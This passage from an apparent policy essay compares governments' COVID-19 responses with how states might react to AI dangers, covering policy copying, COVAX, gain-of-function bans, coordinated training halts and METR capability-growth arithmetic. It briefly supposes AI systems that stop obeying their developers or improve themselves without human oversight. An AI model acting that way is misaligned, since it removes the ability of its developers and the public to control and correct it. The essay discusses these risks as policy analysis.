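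Governments exempted meat plants because people needed the food, and some of the largest workplace outbreaks happened there. If the danger comes from a particular AI model, governments will be least willing to switch it off in the hospitals and power grids that depend on it most, which is also where it could do the most harm. Exempting the model would leave that danger in place, so these services would need an older model, one from another developer, or people who could still do the work.

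Few organisations will know whether they have a workable substitute for their main AI supplier unless they try it. Regulators could require essential services to run without that supplier for one day each year, and to keep enough trained staff and paper records to get through a longer failure. That would cost money in ordinary years, as stockpiling masks would have before 2020.

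## Whether states acted together and whether the effort lasted

Governments took very similar measures in March 2020 but agreed on few of them beforehand. Whether governments coordinate or copy each other hardly matters for school closures, because closures protect a country's own people whatever happens in neighboring countries. It matters much more when masks or vaccines are scarce, or when a laboratory accident in one country could start a pandemic.

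### Copying the neighbours

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) measured how far governments copied each other in 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. It used the Oxford tracker to date 138 adoptions of five nationwide measures: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement within the country, and running a public information campaign. Four of the measures reached about 80% of the countries within two weeks in March, although the virus had spread much further in some countries than in others.

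They then estimated what raised or lowered the rate at which countries adopted a measure, counting from each country's first confirmed case. Each earlier adoption in the same region, such as Northern Europe, raised the rate by about 32%:

*adoption rate = rate with no earlier adopters nearby × 1.32ⁿ*

Here *n* is the number of countries in the region that already have the measure. A country with five earlier adopters in its region would adopt the measure at about four times the rate of an otherwise identical country with none (1.32⁵ ≈ 4.0). A country's own death rate was a weak predictor of adoption. Replacing deaths with confirmed cases did not change the main results.

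More democratic countries were slower to act but responded more to what their neighbours did. The study rates democracy from 0 to 100, and its estimates imply that one more nearby country adopting a measure made almost no difference to a country scoring 60, but raised the rate of adoption by about half for a country scoring 90. Leaders who have to win elections may worry more about looking like the last to act, and copying others also gives them some protection from blame if a measure turns out badly.

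The study can't fully separate copying from a shared threat. An outbreak in a neighbouring country is evidence that the virus is coming, so a government that reacts to it may be using good judgement. Alarm was also rising everywhere in mid-March, and some of its effect could look like neighbours' influence in a model that counts days from each country's first case. Sebhatu and colleagues allowed for WHO's pandemic announcement of 11 March and got the same results. They found that adoptions across the whole OECD mattered less than those nearby, which is hard to explain by worldwide alarm alone.

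Governments paid some attention to their own circumstances. Densely populated countries acted sooner, and countries with more hospital beds acted later, perhaps because they felt less pressure. But copying one another probably explains much of why such different countries acted within the same two weeks. Copying also meant that some locked down too early or too late for their own epidemics.

### Closed borders

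States had an agreement about travel, and most of them ignored it. Under the International Health Regulations, countries agree to report outbreaks quickly, and in return others agree not to cut them off without good reason. *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* explains that a government may restrict travel beyond WHO's advice only if it has scientific grounds and no milder measure would work. When WHO declared the emergency on 30 January 2020, it advised against any restrictions on travel or trade.

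By then, more than 60% of WHO's members had adopted some kind of travel measure, according to *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year* (Grépin, Song and colleagues, 2024). Some of these were only health checks on arrival. Grépin and colleagues counted 11,431 measures in 2020, including changes to earlier ones, and about half of WHO's members closed their borders completely at some point that year. In the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014–16 West African Ebola epidemic, only 25 to 33% of countries adopted travel measures.

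*The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) describes how little influence WHO's advice could have. On 3 February, Seif Al-Abri, who ran disease surveillance in Oman, told a government committee that WHO did not recommend travel restrictions. Half an hour after leaving the meeting, he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China. Canada at first took WHO's regulations more seriously. *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* recounts that the country's chief public health officer said Canada would be "called to account" if it did anything different. Some provinces imposed their own travel restrictions instead of waiting.

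WHO's advice may have been wrong, though. *Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats* notes that several countries in Asia and the Pacific kept infections low throughout 2020 by combining strong travel restrictions with other measures, while Europe and North America restricted travel late and had large outbreaks. So a government that broke the bargain by closing its border early could also have been protecting its people.

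Travel bans harmed the warning system by giving countries a reason to delay announcing dangerous variants. In November 2021, South African scientists found the Omicron variant and reported it within days. Dozens of countries promptly banned flights from southern Africa, and South Africa's government complained that they were punishing it for good science.

### Masks and other medical goods

By late April 2020, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that restricted exports of medical goods such as masks, gloves and ventilators. Only 22 restricted food exports. More restricted medical goods because masks were already scarce, and a government that kept exporting them could expect to run out at home.

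Even European Union members failed to cooperate at first. Italy asked its partners for masks in late February, and no member state offered any. In early March, Germany banned exports of protective equipment and France requisitioned its supply, although the EU is supposed to be a single market. On 15 March the European Commission introduced controls on exports from the EU as a whole, and the two governments relaxed their restrictions on sales to other members. Four days later the Commission created a common stockpile. The EU had restored cooperation among its members within about three weeks, partly by restricting exports to countries outside the EU instead.

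### COVAX and the race for vaccines

COVAX was the most ambitious attempt at coordinated action during the pandemic. WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) set it up in 2020 to buy and distribute vaccines worldwide, and about 190 countries took part. Rich countries were to pay for their own doses, and donors were to pay for those of poor countries. COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

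COVAX delivered 957 million doses, less than half its target and under 10% of all doses given worldwide, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*. High-income countries' contracts reserved about a fifth of COVAX's doses for them. Low-income countries, with about 9% of the world's people, had received 0.75% of the doses given by that December (73 million of 9.72 billion). African countries had expected 66 million doses from COVAX in the first half of 2021 but got 18.2 million, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*.

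The main reason was that rich countries had bought the early supply of vaccines by the time COVAX had money to spend. *A new definition for global bioethics* cites an estimate that countries with 14% of the world's population had reserved more than half of the doses. COVAX's rules allowed this. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* explains that COVAX guaranteed paying countries enough for 20% of their people, but left them free to sign separate deals with manufacturers and encouraged them to treat COVAX as insurance. Elected leaders did not want to stop at 20%, so they made those deals.

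India stopped most vaccine exports in spring 2021, during its Delta wave. COVAX had counted on the Serum Institute of India for much of its early supply, and exports to COVAX did not resume until November. In October 2020, India and South Africa had proposed suspending patents on COVID-19 products so that more factories could make them. More than 100 countries eventually supported the proposal, but COVAX avoided taking a position, and trade ministers agreed only to a narrow version in June 2022.

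COVAX did better later. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies and, by its own estimate, prevented 2.7 million deaths in the lower-income ones, according to Gavi (2023). In those lower-income economies, 57% of people had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide. COVAX roughly met its 2021 target two years late, after the worst year for deaths and once rich countries had more vaccine than they could use.

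### Where cooperation worked

Scientists cooperated much better than governments. A team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, without waiting for official permission. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. The American company Moderna had designed its vaccine by 13 January and gave a volunteer the first dose on 16 March. Britain approved the vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. The previous record, for the mumps vaccine, was about four years. Researchers around the world later shared more than 15 million virus genomes through GISAID, a database that let them track new variants.

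A country gives up little by sharing a genome, because it can still use the data afterwards, but each vaccine dose it sends abroad leaves one fewer at home. Sharing genomes can still be risky, because other countries may suspend flights from a country that reports a dangerous variant, as they did with South Africa. Scientists therefore can't count on governments to let them share everything.

National rivalry also did much to speed up vaccine development. The American government put more than $10 billion into its own programme, Operation Warp Speed, and paid for large-scale production before anyone knew which vaccines would work. It did so partly to get the first doses. The science was international, but much of the money came with conditions about who would get vaccines first.

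The EU's joint purchase of vaccines is a better example of states giving up an advantage. In June 2020 Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands had begun buying vaccines as a group, and they could easily have continued without the smaller members. Instead, the Commission negotiated for all 27 members and offered each a share in proportion to its population, so Malta could start vaccinating at the same time as Germany. By November 2021 the Commission had signed contracts for up to 4.6 billion doses, about ten for every person in the EU.

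These purchases were also part of the reason COVAX ran short. *Public Health and Political Corporate Social Responsibility* draws on interviews and press coverage to identify deals by individual countries and the EU as the main obstacle to companies supplying COVAX. The EU behaved much like a single rich country toward the rest of the world, though its members cooperated well with one another because they already had common institutions and money, which are among the conditions Chatham House considers necessary.

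### New rules after the emergency

WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert than the one it declared in January 2020. This gives the word "pandemic" a legal meaning, but it would not have helped the committee that split in January 2020, because it added a stronger alert rather than a milder one. The United States rejected the amendments.

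The larger reform is the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025. Governments would have to plan for pandemics, strengthen surveillance and help more countries make medicines. The treaty explicitly denies WHO any power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination, and has no penalties for states that break it.

The agreement is also not in force. Countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and 60 countries must then ratify it. The annex would set up a system for countries to quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO during a pandemic and donate at least half of that. This is meant to prevent a repeat of 2021, when countries that had shared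 their data could not buy the vaccines.

The annex was due in May 2026. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that on 22 May the World Health Assembly gave negotiators another year because they still disagreed on the main parts of the system. In July the African countries and the European Union proposed rival models. Both included a laboratory network and binding contracts with manufacturers, but they differed over who would hold the samples and data and when a company's obligations would begin. More than 80 countries had already drafted standard contracts. Others wanted the annex to set only minimum terms and leave WHO to negotiate the rest.

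In June, WHO's Director-General and Brazil's president wrote in WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) that "the world must finish what it started". Talks in September ended without consensus, although *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes delegates as calm and moving closer together. After the November round, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target for finishing the annex, more than seven years after the first emergency declaration.

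The annex may also rely on weak leverage. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, points out that a company that refuses the terms can often get the same virus or sequence elsewhere, and that proving which sample went into which vaccine may be impractical. Love would attach the obligation to the sale of the product instead, since a manufacturer needs governments' permission to sell it. This would require the cooperation of countries with large markets, and the country with the largest market has left.

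The United States has twice begun to leave WHO. President Trump gave notice in July 2020, during the pandemic, and President Biden cancelled it in January 2021. Trump started again on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States had been WHO's largest funder, giving about $1.3 billion in 2022–23. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. The United States, which had reported more COVID-19 deaths than any other country, therefore has no vote on the treaty meant to prevent the next pandemic.

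### Money for the next pandemic

Preparedness funding has fallen short as well. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank launched that November, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds, in 2023 and 2024. That is about 4% of the estimated need over two years, though the Fund expects its grants to attract other money. In 2022 CEPI asked donors for $3.5 billion to develop vaccines faster, but its main fundraising summit raised only about $1.5 billion.

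In 2022 Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years, but did not get it. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and BioNTech had produced so quickly. A year later there were signs of a change. Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to rebuild the White House's biodefence capacity. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is reviving work it had cut, for fear that AI could help people carry out biological attacks.

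All this fits Martin's theory that the reaction fades with the danger. Some gains have survived, including the vaccine technology and the amended regulations. But the pandemic, which killed about 22 million people, has not led to lasting funding anywhere near what experts asked for.

### Gain-of-function research as the hardest test

Gain-of-function research changes pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous, often to learn how they might evolve or to design vaccines in advance. Restricting the riskiest experiments would affect few laboratories and place almost no burden on the public. This should be one of the easier lessons to learn from a pandemic, even for people who think the virus came from an animal market. Pessimists about AI therefore saw governments' failure to ban the research as some of the strongest evidence from the pandemic for their view.

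Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, raised the missing ban in a 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI. He treated the pandemic as a general failure of government and the missing ban as a clear case of it. Ngo suggested that COVID-19 also showed how wary people are of new technology, and that the same wariness might slow AI. Yudkowsky objected that Ngo was taking a "massive massive failure" and looking for an interpretation in which governments would do exactly the right thing next time.

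A reader objected to Ngo that if wariness were strong enough to matter, gain-of-function research would not exist, yet it did. Ngo replied that he was giving an example of a reading that Yudkowsky had overlooked by choosing only pessimistic ones, not predicting a sensible response to AI. He said that powerful forces hold back technologies such as nuclear power, vaccines and genetic engineering, but that these forces are poorly targeted. If they were even roughly rational, he argued, banning gain-of-function research would be among their top priorities. He added that opponents of the research had once won a ban, but it hadn't lasted.

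The vaccine campaign fits Ngo's description. In March 2021 more than a dozen European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over rare blood clots, though COVID-19 was then a much greater danger to most adults. This gives little reason to hope that wariness will make AI safe, because people may resist useful products while ignoring research they never see.

Ngo was referring to a pause in American funding that began in 2014. The policy has changed several times since.

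| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | After accidents at federal laboratories, the government pauses funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. |
| December 2017 | It ends the pause and has officials review risky proposals one by one. |
| May 2024 | The Biden administration announces wider oversight, to begin a year later. |
| May 2025 | President Trump suspends federally funded work that might be dangerous, and orders a new policy within 120 days. |
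| July 2026 | The new policy appears, more than ten months late, and prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". |

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven results that can make an experiment dangerous. They include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, letting it infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct one. The policy bans experiments that could seriously harm society and that either aim at one of these results or have a substantial risk of producing it. If a project only might meet these criteria, an independent board reviews it first. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

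NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement by the head of the main American funder of medical research, calls the policy the first explicit prohibition. Soares was right in 2022 that the pandemic had not led to a ban, but the United States now has a partial one, so the pessimists' best example is out of date.

The ban has large gaps. It covers only federal money, and the policy states that stopping all such research in the United States would need a new law. The policy only encourages laboratories that take no federal money to follow the rules. Work done entirely on computers is mostly exempt, even if it designs new pathogens. Because the ban came from the executive, a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress. Other countries have not joined it, and the treaty against biological weapons allows defensive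 research and has no inspectors.

Scientists disagree about whether the ban targets the right research. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on research to prevent and treat disease. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the vague wording could make the policy either too loose or too strict. The 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 remain paused until agencies publish detailed guidance, which was due in mid-November, and set up the new reviews. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so the policy is the kind of blunt rule that Barnett feared for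 AI.

The policy also bans funding for the creation of mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned that immune systems might not recognise them. The ban followed 19 months later, a rare case of a government acting on a risk before an accident. Few people had careers or money invested in mirror life, which made it far easier to give up than AI would be.

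The history of gain-of-function policy supports a milder pessimism than Yudkowsky's. The United States had paused some of this research before the pandemic, resumed it, and took more than five years after the virus appeared to suspend it again. It did so only after a change of president, and many supporters of the decision were convinced that the virus had leaked from a Chinese laboratory. So a government can learn such a lesson, but it may do so slowly, for partisan reasons, and without persuading any other country to follow.

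### What imitation could do about AI

Copying one another's lockdowns worked well enough for countries because each lockdown protected the country that imposed it. If nine countries out of ten lock down, people in those nine are safer, and they can close their borders to the tenth. A halt to AI training is different if the danger is a system that could do harm anywhere. Suppose ten countries can build such a system, nine stop, and the tenth is a year behind. The halt then delays the system by about a year, or less if the tenth country hires researchers and buys chips that the others no longer use.

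If nine countries restricted AI and a tenth did not, the nine might not hold back for long. Each would see that its restraint was giving the tenth a lead, and the first to resume would give the rest a reason to do the same. Sebhatu and colleagues thought it likely that governments would copy each other in lifting COVID-19 restrictions as well as in adopting them. In March 2020 leaders worried about being the last to close their schools, but with AI they may worry at least as much about being the last to have the technology, and so copy each other's investments rather than limits.

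Copying other countries' rules could still help considerably with harms that stay mostly within one country. If an AI system gave dangerous medical advice or disrupted a national payment network, a government could require testing or withdraw the system, and its own people would benefit whether or not others followed. Neighbouring countries could then adopt a rule that seemed to work. Companies may also prefer to build one product that meets the rules of the strictest large market, which would spread those rules to countries that never adopted them.

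Even a halt to AI training might start with states copying one another, without a treaty. Only a few states have companies at the forefront of AI, so a halt would need far fewer governments to act than the response in 2020 did. If one of these states stopped training after a frightening incident, its rivals might follow for fear of the same accident. But they would have to believe that the danger applied to their own systems and that the first state had really stopped. In 2020 anyone could see whether a neighbouring country had closed its schools, but a training run inside a data centre is much easier to hide.

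Keeping such a halt in place would therefore require coordinated action, with inspections and penalties for states that broke the agreement. COVAX shows what the design should avoid, because its rules let the richest members make their own vaccine deals while remaining members. The EU's vaccine purchases are more encouraging, because Germany stayed in a scheme that shared doses by population even though it could have bought its own. An AI agreement might also hold if members got something valuable, such as access to advanced chips or to each other's safest models, and lost it if they resumed training alone.

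## Whether AI harms would provoke the same reaction

No government will agree to halt AI training unless something alarms it. COVID-19 alarmed most governments within a few weeks of reaching their countries, but several things that made people react so strongly in 2020 could be missing when AI does harm. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of how each difference would affect the reaction.

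| Feature | COVID-19 | Visible AI harm | Likely reaction to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily counts of deaths | Published in most countries | None, and incidents come one at a time | Weaker |
| Familiarity of the danger | Everyone has been ill | Nobody has lived through a loss of control over AI | Weaker, though novelty can frighten people too |
| Clear cause | A virus that a test could detect | A model, its developer, its user, or all three | Weaker |
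| Private gain from caution | Staying at home protected whoever did it | A developer that pauses may lose to one that doesn't | Weaker |
| Benefits lost by stopping | Work, school and company, for almost everyone | Mostly future products, if only training stops | Stronger |
| Organised opposition | Little in the first weeks | Rich companies that already employ lobbyists | Weaker |
| Rivalry between states | Little to gain from locking down last | A possible lead in a powerful technology | Weaker |
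| Whether a late response still works | Yes, at a cost in lives, if R falls below 1 | Only if nobody has built the dangerous system yet | Uncertain |

Most of the rows suggest a weaker reaction, but one difference could outweigh the others. A halt to training would require so little sacrifice from most voters that they might accept it with much less fear than they needed to accept a lockdown.

### What people would notice

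Martin's thermostat depended on daily figures, but AI harms are more likely to come as separate incidents. In the quiet months between them, people can relax even if the danger is still growing.

Researchers publish figures for AI that rise steadily, but these measure what AI can do, and companies keep some of the most informative ones secret. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public with less information to react to.

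*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, from what METR could publish, that Anthropic's AI was improving at roughly twice its earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. The acceleration is much harder to see in Anthropic's released models, so outsiders could reasonably think little had changed. Britain had a similar problem in early March 2020, when it was testing too few people to detect most of its cases.

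Blame will also be harder to assign. A swab could show whether a patient had COVID-19, but after an AI accident, the developer can blame the customer for using the model carelessly and the customer can blame the developer in turn. One of them usually holds the records that would settle the dispute.

Even when a technology has clearly caused harm, people seldom give it up if it is still useful to them. Many countries banned the pesticide DDT after it had nearly wiped out several species of bird, but farmers had other pesticides. Airships were already losing to aeroplanes before the *Hindenburg* burned. The large nuclear powers have scrapped many warheads but kept enough to deter an attack. More hopefully, South Africa dismantled its whole nuclear arsenal. A halt to training new AI models would also be easier to accept than these cases suggest, because people rarely miss a product they have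 never had.

AI companies could still organise against a similar emergency response. Restaurants and airlines had only days to object to the lockdowns, and governments then paid many of them to stay closed. AI companies have had years to prepare, and millions of their customers might take their side. One commenter on Martin's essay expects AI to become persuasive enough to weaken any law against it.

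### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there would never be a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which smoke entered a room while students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors sat with them and pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

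Yudkowsky's explanation is that people look calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but it solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but none so clear that people could all act on it without embarrassment.

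He argues partly that even the inventors of a technology often fail to foresee it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Outsiders know even less than the leading team, and they can dismiss each new success by deciding the task was easier than it looked, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion.

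Yudkowsky also doubted that confident predictions about AGI rested on much thought. At a conference where most of a panel had agreed that AGI was far away, he asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers: unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and scoring 80 to 90% on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to.

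COVID-19 had something like a fire alarm. When WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020, it told doctors little they didn't already know, but every government heard it at the same time. Lockdowns in neighbouring countries probably had a similar effect, by making strict measures look normal.

Matthew Barnett's main evidence against Yudkowsky is the burst of official activity in 2023, when AI had done little harm. He also objects to the picture of AI development behind Yudkowsky's claim. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a small team building "a brain in a box in a basement", which would then improve itself within weeks or hours. Society could hardly have reacted to a system it had never seen. Instead, enormous companies released AI systems to the public, and people had years to get used to them and worry about them.

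Later events have also undermined Yudkowsky's point about embarrassment. He expected that shortly before AGI, respectable people might barely dare to say that it was ten years away. Mowshowitz now writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that can fully automate its own improvement less than a year away, and many others also expect it soon. Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI with nobody in control of the process.

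The other part of the argument, that people can always dispute the evidence, has held up better. Twelve days after Mowshowitz's article, Naam (2026) published *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is far less capable at real research than popular extrapolations imply. A government that wanted a reason to wait could find one in either the numbers or the disagreement about them. But governments locked down in March 2020 while people were still arguing over whether the virus was worse than flu, so a strong reaction doesn't require everyone to agree.

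Developers could also build an alarm on purpose. Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower loss means a better model. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Everyone would then know in advance the number at which companies should pause.

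Kaplan welcomes shared limits but warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for them. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. An alarm based on loss alone could therefore fail to go off while models became much more capable.

### When caution only helps others

The most damaging objection to Martin's optimism came from a reader who feared that people had reacted strongly in 2020 only because isolating, which helped everyone, was also the best way to protect themselves. If so, the public had reached the same selfish conclusion as the forum's members, a few weeks after them. The reader thought this would also explain why most governments did so little in January and February, and concluded that nobody should count on a similar reaction to a danger where protecting oneself doesn't also help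 everyone else.

Suppose someone who goes out as usual has a 10% chance of catching the virus this month, and someone who stays at home has a 2% chance. Staying at home removes most of the risk, whatever the neighbours do.

Suppose four companies are training advanced AI, and each has an independent 5% chance this year of causing a disaster that would harm everyone. The chance of at least one disaster is 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴). If one company stops, the chance falls to 14.3%. That company gives up its business to reduce the risk by about 4 percentage points, while its rivals benefit from the same reduction and take its customers. If all four stopped, the risk would be zero, and each might prefer that outcome but still refuse to stop first. States have the same problem, and also fear that a rival could use advanced AI against them.

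The pandemic gives this objection some support. Even without stay-at-home orders, people avoided busy shops to protect themselves. Governments mostly put their own people first when caution or generosity mainly helped foreigners, as with exports of masks and vaccines. But self-interest doesn't explain everything. Most young adults complied with lockdowns, even though they had to give up a great deal and were in little danger from the virus.

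Caution about AI could also be profitable in at least three ways. One is liability. If courts make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, a careless company will lose money. But no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected bill is at most $5 billion, which is 1% of its worth. Liability is therefore a weaker incentive to prevent the disasters people fear most than to prevent ordinary accidents.

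Public anger could do more, because it could push a government to make all of its country's AI companies pause at once. A company that would be ruined by pausing alone would lose much less if its rivals had to pause too, and some companies might welcome the order. Elected leaders would have a selfish reason to give the order, since voters may punish them for ignoring a visible danger. This would solve the problem within one country, but countries would still be competing with each other.

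Fear of losing control of one's own AI systems is closest to the reasoning that led people to stay at home during the pandemic. A system that stopped obeying its developer would probably endanger that developer first. Similarly, a government that put such a system in charge of its weapons or police would probably be the first to be endangered. Anyone who believed their own system might stop obeying them would have good reason to stop developing or using it, even if their rivals carried on. The proposals from Pachocki and Kaplan suggest that some developers already worry about this.

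How much fear of AI slows its development depends on whose system people fear. A company that trusts itself more than its rivals may conclude that building advanced AI first is the safest course. A company that thinks its own model is slightly risky may still prefer that risk to falling behind. Even after a frightening incident, other developers might blame the carelessness of the company involved and see little reason to slow down.

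### How much a delay costs

Rohin Shah's reply to Krakovna, that a two-month reaction would be quick enough if AI took years to become dangerous, can be put into numbers. Anything that doubles at a steady rate grows by

*growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)*

If an epidemic doubles every three days, an eight-week delay allows 18.7 doublings (56 ÷ 3), which multiplies infections by about 416,000 and would turn 100 infections into 42 million. In practice, growing immunity and the caution of frightened people would slow the virus before it infected that many, but such fast growth is why a few weeks mattered so much in early 2020.

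For AI, the nearest equivalent is METR's "time horizon", which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in detail. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long each takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is how long an expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not the time the model takes, which is usually much shorter than a person's.

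METR updated its figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take an expert about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The table also uses three older doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

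| What grows | Doubling time | Delay | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections in an unchecked epidemic | 3 days | 8 weeks | × 416,000 |
| AI task length, latest estimate | 3.6 months | 2 months | × 1.5 |
| AI task length, latest estimate | 3.6 months | 2 years | × 102 |
| AI task length, trend from 2019 | 196 days | 2 years | × 13 |
| AI task length, trend from 2023 | 131 days | 2 years | × 48 |
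| AI task length, trend from 2024 | 89 days | 2 years | × 295 |

A two-month delay would take AI from 40-hour tasks to tasks of about 59 hours, so on this measure Shah is right that governments could respond as slowly as they did in 2020 without falling too far behind. AI would need about five and a half years to double as many times as the epidemic does in eight weeks. But legislatures often need two years to pass a complicated law, and a delay that long would be much more serious, because it would take AI from 40-hour tasks to tasks of about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work.

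These figures are sensitive to the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But even a 10% change could lower the two-year growth from 102-fold to 67-fold or raise it to 170-fold.

The rate may not stay constant either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) studied figures for 13 OpenAI models and found that since February 2026 the loss has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Loss and task length are different measures, so this doesn't mean the doubling time is seven times shorter. But if the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, task length would grow more than 10,000-fold during a two-year delay.

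### Capability is not harm

The calculation estimates how much stronger AI would become during a delay, but not how many people the delay would hurt. When infections double, about twice as many people fall ill and some of them die, but a doubling in the length of task that AI can do doesn't necessarily leave anyone worse off. A capable model may do no harm for years if its developer controls it well, while a weaker one could do a great deal of harm if a criminal used it.

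Harm might also stay low until AI reached some threshold and then rise very quickly. In that case the important figure is the time left before the threshold:

*time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)*

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach a threshold at twice its present level in 3.6 months, one at ten times in a year, and one at a thousand times in three years. A government that took two months to react would have less than two months to spare before the nearest threshold, but it could waste two years and still have one left before the furthest. Nobody knows where such a threshold is, or whether task length is the right way to measure it.

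Task length is also an imperfect measure of capability. In January METR (2026) pointed out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration. Faisal reports that models still do worse than people on open-ended work that needs judgement. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate the length of real tasks that AI can reliably do by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. At the growth rate on METR's chart, this means that performance on real tasks lags the extrapolations by about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would give governments even more time.

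The same proportional increase in task length can be harder at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Some periods of rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete may therefore reflect an easy stretch of the scale.

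The calculation also leaves out the effects of government action. A lockdown that brings R below 1 makes infections fall, so a country that reacts late can eventually return to its earlier number of infections, though it can't reverse the deaths. But a halt to training leaves AI at the level it has reached, because companies keep the models they have already trained. Copies of some models may also be on computers that no government can find.

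### How long a late ban would last

A late ban on large training runs might also stop working after a few years, as a commenter on Martin's essay warned, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that training needs.

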